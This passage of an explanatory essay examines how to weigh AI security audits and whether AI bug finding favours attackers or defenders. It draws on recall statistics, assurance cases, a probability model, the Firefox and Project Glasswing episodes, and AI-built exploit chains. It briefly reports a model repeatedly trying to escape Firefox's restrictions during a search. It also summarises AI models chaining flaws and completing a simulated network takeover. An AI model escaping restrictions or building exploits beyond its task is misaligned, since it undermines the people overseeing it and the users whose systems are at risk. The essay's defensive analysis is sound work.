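| Recall for memory errors | 36 of 40 flaws planted in copies of this code (90%, and at least 78% with 95% confidence) |
| Recall for login flaws | 9 of 20 planted flaws (45%, and at least 25% with 95% confidence) |
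| Suspicions | 212, of which 203 were false, 7 were ordinary bugs and 2 are unresolved. An appendix gives the reasons for each verdict. |
| Parts not reached | Error handling when the disk is full, and the bundled compression library |
| Valid until | Someone changes the code in scope, or a clearly better model becomes available |

Reporting recall by bug class makes a large difference to what the reader can conclude. Suppose a reader thought a serious memory error and a serious login flaw were each 50% likely. If the planted flaws were representative, the clean result lowers the probability of a memory error to about 9%, but that of a login flaw only to about 35%. A reader given only the overall recall of 75% would have worried too much about memory errors and too little about login flaws.

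The reader still has to trust whoever measured the recall. Public testing facilities might help. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, for testing AI on tasks such as vulnerability scanning. Participants will remain responsible for their own testing methods, so their figures won't automatically be comparable. The Commission also plans criteria for outside evaluators, but these will cover evaluations of AI models, not software audits done by AI.

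### Turning the report into an argument

The specimen lists facts, but it doesn't explain why they would justify putting the server online. An *assurance case* connects a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. Engineers use assurance cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

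For the server, the claim could be that a stranger on the network can't read another user's messages in release 2.3. The argument could be that there are three ways for a message to leak and that the evidence makes each of them unlikely:

| Way to leak a message | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A read outside the proper memory | The proof for `echo`; for the other code in scope, fuzzing and an audit with 90% recall |
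| A login as someone else | An audit with 45% recall |
| A reply sent to the wrong user | None |

Laid out like this, the case has an obvious gap because the auditors looked for any way to read other users' data, but nobody measured how well their model detects misdirected replies. The owner could plant flaws that misdirect replies and test the model again, or make a weaker claim. A critic should also challenge the argument itself, for example by asking whether a message could leak in a fourth way, perhaps through the bundled compression library, which the audit never reached.

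An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. This risk is probably greater now that a language model can write a convincing assurance case within minutes. It would help if a person or model with no stake in the result looked for flaws in the case.

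### A second opinion from another model

A second audit by a different model helps less if the two models tend to miss the same flaws. The second model's overall recall doesn't show whether they do, because its recall may be much lower on the flaws that the first model missed.

Suppose the first model misses 4 of the 40 planted memory errors and a second model misses 6, for a recall of 85%. If their misses were independent, the second model would catch three or four of the 4 errors the first missed. But if both models miss 3 of the same errors, the second catches only one of those 4, a recall of 25%. Together the two models then find 37 of the 40, one more than the first model alone. An owner who pays for two audits should ask for the second model's recall on the errors the first missed.

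There are good reasons to expect different AI models to miss the same flaws. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran all the versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were multiple-choice questions, so the overlap for software flaws may be quite different.

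Two audits can also miss the same vulnerabilities because they start from the same assumptions, whichever AI models they use. If the owner tells both auditors that administrators are trustworthy, neither will look for what a malicious administrator could do. The second auditor should therefore question the attacker model before starting. It also helps to withhold the first auditor's reasons for dismissing suspected vulnerabilities, so that the second has to reach its own verdicts.

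### Should a clean AI report count for less than a human one?

Sceptics can point out that an AI auditor has no reputation or licence to lose, and that attackers can run the same model for longer. Human auditors can ask a product's owners what the product is for and who might attack it, and may notice that the audit's stated scope leaves out the most dangerous part.

Defenders of AI audits can reply that people miss a lot too. In a 2013 study by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers weren't reliably better.

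Professional auditors have also missed serious flaws. In October 2023 the curl project published a High-severity memory error that had been in its releases since March 2020. Trail of Bits audited curl in the autumn of 2022 and didn't report it, though the auditors may have spent little time on that part of the code. The oldest of the first six vulnerabilities that AISLE found in August 2026 dates from October 2015, so it was present during curl's first external audit in 2016. AISLE's work has led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found, according to Stenberg. This isn't a clean comparison of AI with people, because AISLE worked on curl for about a year, much longer than a normal audit, and skilled people checked what its tools produced.

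The closest thing to a direct contest between people and AI is a 2025 experiment by Justin Lin and colleagues, who had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for ways into a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI system found nine valid vulnerabilities and ranked ahead of nine of the ten professionals, though about 18% of its submissions were invalid. AI models have improved a great deal since then. But the experiment compared what people and agents found on a live network, not how much their reports are worth when they find no vulnerabilities in source code.

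The practical advantage of an AI auditor is that its owner can measure how well it finds flaws. The same model, with the same instructions and budget, can search dozens of copies of a program with planted flaws, starting each search with no memory of the last. Few clients could afford to test a human team that way, and the team would soon realise it was being tested. For the bug classes in such a test, a clean AI report with a measured recall (the share of planted flaws the AI found) should count for at least as much as a clean human report without one. A clean AI report without that measurement deserves little weight, as does a clean human report that doesn't describe the work behind it. Human auditors are probably still better at checking rules that the program's owners never wrote down.

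## Does the asymmetry make AI bug finding favour attackers?

An attacker can run the same AI audit as a program's owner and keep the results secret. Dowd (2021) repeats an old saying on a slide in *Security Technology Arms Race*, that defence has to be right all the time and offence "just once". If the audit finds 50 flaws, the attacker needs only one that works, while the owner has to check and repair all 50, ship the fixes and wait for users to install them. Even then, the owner can't know whether another flaw remains.

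Making bugs easier to find could make the problem worse. When an expert needed months to find a serious flaw in a well-maintained program, few people had the means to attack it. AI removes much of that work for everyone, but repairs still take people's time. If this is right, each better model helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers have less to do once a flaw is found.

### What defenders have on their side

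Defenders have the source code, while attackers often have only the finished product. Defenders can also scan a change before it reaches users. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add that maintainers have the full build system, the tests and the authority to ship a fix.

One fix can also protect every server whose owner installs it. An attacker might spend a month finding the six-byte message that breaks `echo`, but adding one line of code makes that message useless against all the updated servers.

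Finally, any version of a program has a limited number of flaws. If defenders remove them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have little left to find. We can calculate how close defenders have to get to that point.

### A model of the search

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes it in time with probability d. All these events are independent. The attacker holds a particular unfixed flaw with probability a(1 − d), because the attacker has to find it and the defender has to miss it. The chance that this happens for none of the N flaws is (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ, so:

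chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds 5% of them, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time when there is no defender. A defender who fixes 10% of the flaws barely changes that, and one who fixes half lowers it only to 92%. Fixing 90% lowers it to 39%, and fixing 99% lowers it to 5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fixing the second half of the flaws.

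The number of flaws matters just as much. If the program had 1,000 flaws, the defender would have to fix 99.9% of them to get the attacker's chance down to 5%.

### When both sides get better tools

Now suppose that both sides use equally good tools, so that a = d. For a program with 100 flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Unfixed flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
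|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The risk per flaw, a(1 − a), rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, derived the same pattern for *zero-days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. They compared it to building a wall along a border. Invaders can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so the second half is worth much more than the first. They expected automated bug finding to follow the same pattern, giving defenders the advantage only if they could find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than new ones appeared.

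The table is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. With the 50 easy and 50 hard flaws from the earlier comparison of two finders, each side would still find half of all flaws. But both would mostly find the easy ones, so the attacker would hold only 16 unfixed flaws on average instead of 25. As Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, more overlap favours the defender. If both sides ran the same scanner and the defender ran it first, the attacker might find almost nothing new.

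### When one flaw isn't enough

The old saying also depends on one flaw being enough to let the attacker in, which usually isn't true of a modern browser. Each website runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off process with few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process still needs another flaw to get out.

Suppose the 100 flaws are spread evenly over four layers of defence, and the attacker needs one in each. With a at 5% and a defender who fixes 90% of the flaws, the layers cut the attacker's chance from 39% to about 0.02%. If the defender fixes only half the flaws, the chance is 5%, so layers make even a mediocre clean-up worth doing.

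Real layers protect less than this, since a single flaw sometimes gets past several of them. AI also makes it easier to combine flaws. *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* (Tarre, 2026) describes tests by the network company Cloudflare on more than 50 of its own and open-source code collections. Anthropic's Mythos model combined low-severity flaws into more serious exploits, while other leading models often found some of the same flaws but didn't turn them into exploits. A team that postpones every Low-severity fix may therefore leave an attacker the parts of a working exploit.

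### Slow repairs, published fixes and new code

The formula does not account for time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which the attacker finds a flaw after a random delay while the defender searches for the same flaw. Attackers in the model also choose how much effort to make, since an exploit may not be worth building if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair it soon after an attack.

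A calculation with such random delays shows why repair speed matters. Suppose the attacker needs 12 months on average to find a flaw and the defender needs 4. The attacker then finds it first 25% of the time. If the defender also needs two months to repair the flaw and deliver the fix, the attacker's chance of finding it before the fix arrives is 37%. If AI then makes both searches three times as fast but repairs still take two months, that chance rises to 55%, even though the defender still finds flaws three times as fast as the attacker.

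Publishing a fix starts another race, between the users installing it and the attackers studying it. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day the CVE was published. The known attacks on the other 71% came later, when many users could probably have protected themselves by updating.

Shostack + Friends Blog warns that every code change has some chance of introducing a problem, and repairs are code changes too. A defender therefore never faces a fixed stock of 100 flaws. The browser maker Mozilla is otherwise optimistic, but worries that AI-written programs may become too complicated for people to understand. Flaws could then multiply as fast as the tools improve.

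### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Whether fixing flaws hurts attackers depends on how many flaws there are and how often attackers and defenders find the same ones. If there are few flaws, each repair removes a noticeable share of what an attacker could use, but an attacker who loses one of many finds another.

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders found, so looking for flaws did little good. The formula supports this conclusion as long as defenders find only a small share of the flaws.

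Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful programming. About 62% had been in the code since the start of the period, and the rate at which people reported them fell significantly. The supply of old flaws seemed to be shrinking slowly, since half of them took more than two and a half years to surface. Twenty years later, Mythos still found a long-lived bug in OpenBSD.

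*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, provides the best evidence from the attackers' side. They studied more than 200 zero-days collected by a private group. These stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stock within a year. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from public bug records that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. The two studies looked at different flaws, and the RAND figure may be low because skilled searchers tend to find flaws that others miss.

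Either figure is bad for defenders. Even if a year of searching gave them a 20% chance of fixing each flaw, the attacker in the example would still succeed 98% of the time. Rescorla was probably right about 2005, but AI changes both numbers. It finds many more flaws, and different people using it often find the same ones, as maintainers see from duplicate reports.

### Firefox's 271 fixes

The Firefox browser is a good test of whether a defender can find most of a program's vulnerabilities. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files. According to Anthropic, the model found another fifty inputs that crashed the browser while the researchers were checking and submitting the first vulnerability. The search produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities.

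Then Mozilla used an early version of Mythos. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, 180 of them rated high severity. Including bugs from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* boldly concludes from this that, since software defects are finite, defenders "can finally find them all". Attackers used to have an advantage because they could pay an expert to read code for months and find one flaw that defenders' fuzzers had missed. According to Mozilla, Mythos removes that advantage because it can find every kind of flaw that people can. It also hasn't found any that an elite researcher couldn't have found, so Mozilla doesn't expect future models to reveal entirely new kinds.

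The argument about the gap is convincing, but the 271 fixes don't show that few flaws remain. Except for any introduced in the meantime, all 271 flaws were still there after Opus 4.6 had finished, and a better model may likewise find flaws that Mythos missed. A month later, Mythos missed at least ten vulnerabilities in curl. Every program has a finite number of flaws, so calling the number finite doesn't show how large it is.

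Mozilla's experience also supports removing whole bug classes. When its engineers read the logs of the search, they saw the model repeatedly trying to escape the browser's restrictions in a way that an earlier design change had blocked. That change protected Firefox without anyone having to find the individual flaws.

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Users also have to install those patches, and one of the first readers to comment had just realised that they hadn't updated Firefox.

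### A head start for thirteen companies

Anthropic gave a few large companies access to Mythos in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, and withheld it from the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing 13 of the companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude.

Over six months, the companies with access published about 120% more vulnerabilities than expected from the comparison, or 36 more per month for a company that used to publish 29. High-impact vulnerabilities were about two and a half times the expected number. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40%, but that comparison ends in May, before disclosures rose most.

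The share of these vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because the companies published more vulnerabilities. If a company publishes 200 vulnerabilities instead of 100 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves even though defenders have prevented no attacks. Of the vulnerabilities the companies published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. These numbers rule out a doubling but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

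The study is more reassuring about the danger of publishing so many flaws. Public exploit code for the companies' products rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but Mosk found no evidence that attackers used the additional vulnerabilities. Any reduction in attacks would take time to show, because most of the zero-days used that summer had probably been developed before April.

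Other software benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on these companies' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. They seem to have moved to software where they didn't have to compete with Mythos.

But attackers did not have Mythos, so the experiment tested the most favourable case for defenders, in which d rises and a stays the same. Defenders can't keep that advantage for long. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, do about as well at hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos, comparable open models would have arrived by about November 2026.

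### Finding outpaces fixing

Mosk found no sign that the surge in discoveries slowed repairs. For flaws reported through one large disclosure programme, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, and Linux distributions still typically shipped fixes within a day of publication. But these figures cover only flaws that became public. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while the 13 companies disclosed about 470 additional vulnerabilities a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take nearly two years, though flaws in a company's internal systems may never become public.

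Pesoli and colleagues use the word *bugonomics* for the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs. They argue that AI has made suspected flaws easy to find, so the bottleneck is now the capacity to check them, write safe repairs and release those repairs. They would judge a scanning programme by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

Under the formula, a defender who finds 99% of the flaws and fixes every one it finds holds the attacker's chance to 5%. If the defender has time to fix only 80% of what it finds, d drops to 79% and the attacker's chance rises to 65%. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, fewer than 1% of the potential bugs it had found were fully patched, according to Tom's Hardware. Repairs of Anthropic's open-source findings were still far behind in November. An attacker with a similar model may find the remaining bugs before someone fixes them.

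Attackers must also turn a flaw into a working exploit, which costs money. In 2024 one broker offered up to $3 million for a way into Chrome and up to $7 million for one into an iPhone. Defenders can add to the expense, for instance with decoy code. In Anthropic's early Firefox work, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with security features removed.

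Many attackers also don't need new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by using stolen credentials in 22%. If phishing an employee is cheaper than finding a zero-day, cheaper zero-days will change little until they cost less than phishing. Fixing every flaw in a program would also stop only some attacks.

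### Exploit chains and official warnings

By October 2026, AI could build much more than crude exploits. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each one achieves:

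| Target | What an attacker would gain | What the attack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Running code on the user's computer | One visit to a web page |
| Safari | Reading data from other sites where the user is signed in | One visit to a web page |
| Android | Copying photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone |
| Windows | Keeping a server offline | A server that uses the HTTP/3 protocol |
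| Linux | Full control of a server | A server that accepts multipath TCP, an uncommon type of connection |

The Chrome attack combined four flaws. Anthropic says that only a few specialist teams had built such chains before, and that the model needed little human involvement. Anthropic doesn't explain what people did at each step, so outsiders can't judge how much of the work the model did alone.

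These results weaken the argument that layers of security will protect defenders. Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome, 13 of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. An attacker with the same model would have had many ways through each layer. But Anthropic reported every flaw to the software's maker before publishing, and all of them now have fixes, so the same search also protected people who install the updates.

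Mosk cites reports that Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about Mythos in April, and that the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The AI Security Institute had just tested Mythos on a simulated company network, where it completed all 32 steps of a full takeover in three of ten attempts.

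Those networks had no active defenders. On a real network that someone is monitoring, an intruder also has to avoid notice at every step, so the old saying favours the defender, because a single alarm may be enough to stop the attack.

### Where the balance tilts

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side the balance favours is very useful, since the task is to push it towards defence either way. A single answer for all software would indeed mean little, but the people who run a particular system still need to know how exposed they are, which depends mostly on how fast fixes reach it.

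Browsers, current phones and large cloud services are in the best position because their makers can afford repeated scans, test changes before release and deliver fixes automatically, and because an attacker usually needs several flaws at once. AI bug finding probably favours their defenders, after a dangerous period in which they work through the backlog of unfixed flaws. Aspen Digital sees signs that defenders may be gaining, especially in software security, but notes that there has been no good way to measure the balance between attackers and defenders across the internet.

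Many people search well-known open-source projects such as curl for flaws, and the maintainers repair them quickly, but a fix doesn't protect anyone until other companies include it in their products. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix. Small projects are worse off because they may have nobody to read bug reports, while an attacker can scan their code for a few dollars.

AI bug finding favours attackers most clearly in routers, cameras and other devices that seldom receive updates, because flaws found there often go unfixed. In Mosk's data, the exploited vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products were mostly in such devices. Attackers were already using only a quarter of them on the day of publication, compared with more than half at the Glasswing companies, and the first public evidence of attacks typically came 175 days after publication. Slow detection explains some of that delay,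 but the delay also suggests that published flaws stay useful to attackers for a long time.

Most organisations use all these kinds of software together. Suppose a company runs 20 programs and an attacker has a 5% chance of holding an unfixed flaw in each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of having a way into at least one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions of an eventual advantage for defenders assume that companies invest in defence. A hospital or town council with old software and no security staff may face attackers with 2026 tools while its own defences have not improved.

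Such organisations can't realistically run AI audits of everything they use. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends defences that protect many users at once, since attackers reuse one exploit against many victims. Automatic updates do this, and so does a supplier that scans its product once for all its customers. If a device's maker no longer provides fixes, the only reliable remedy may be to disconnect or replace the device.
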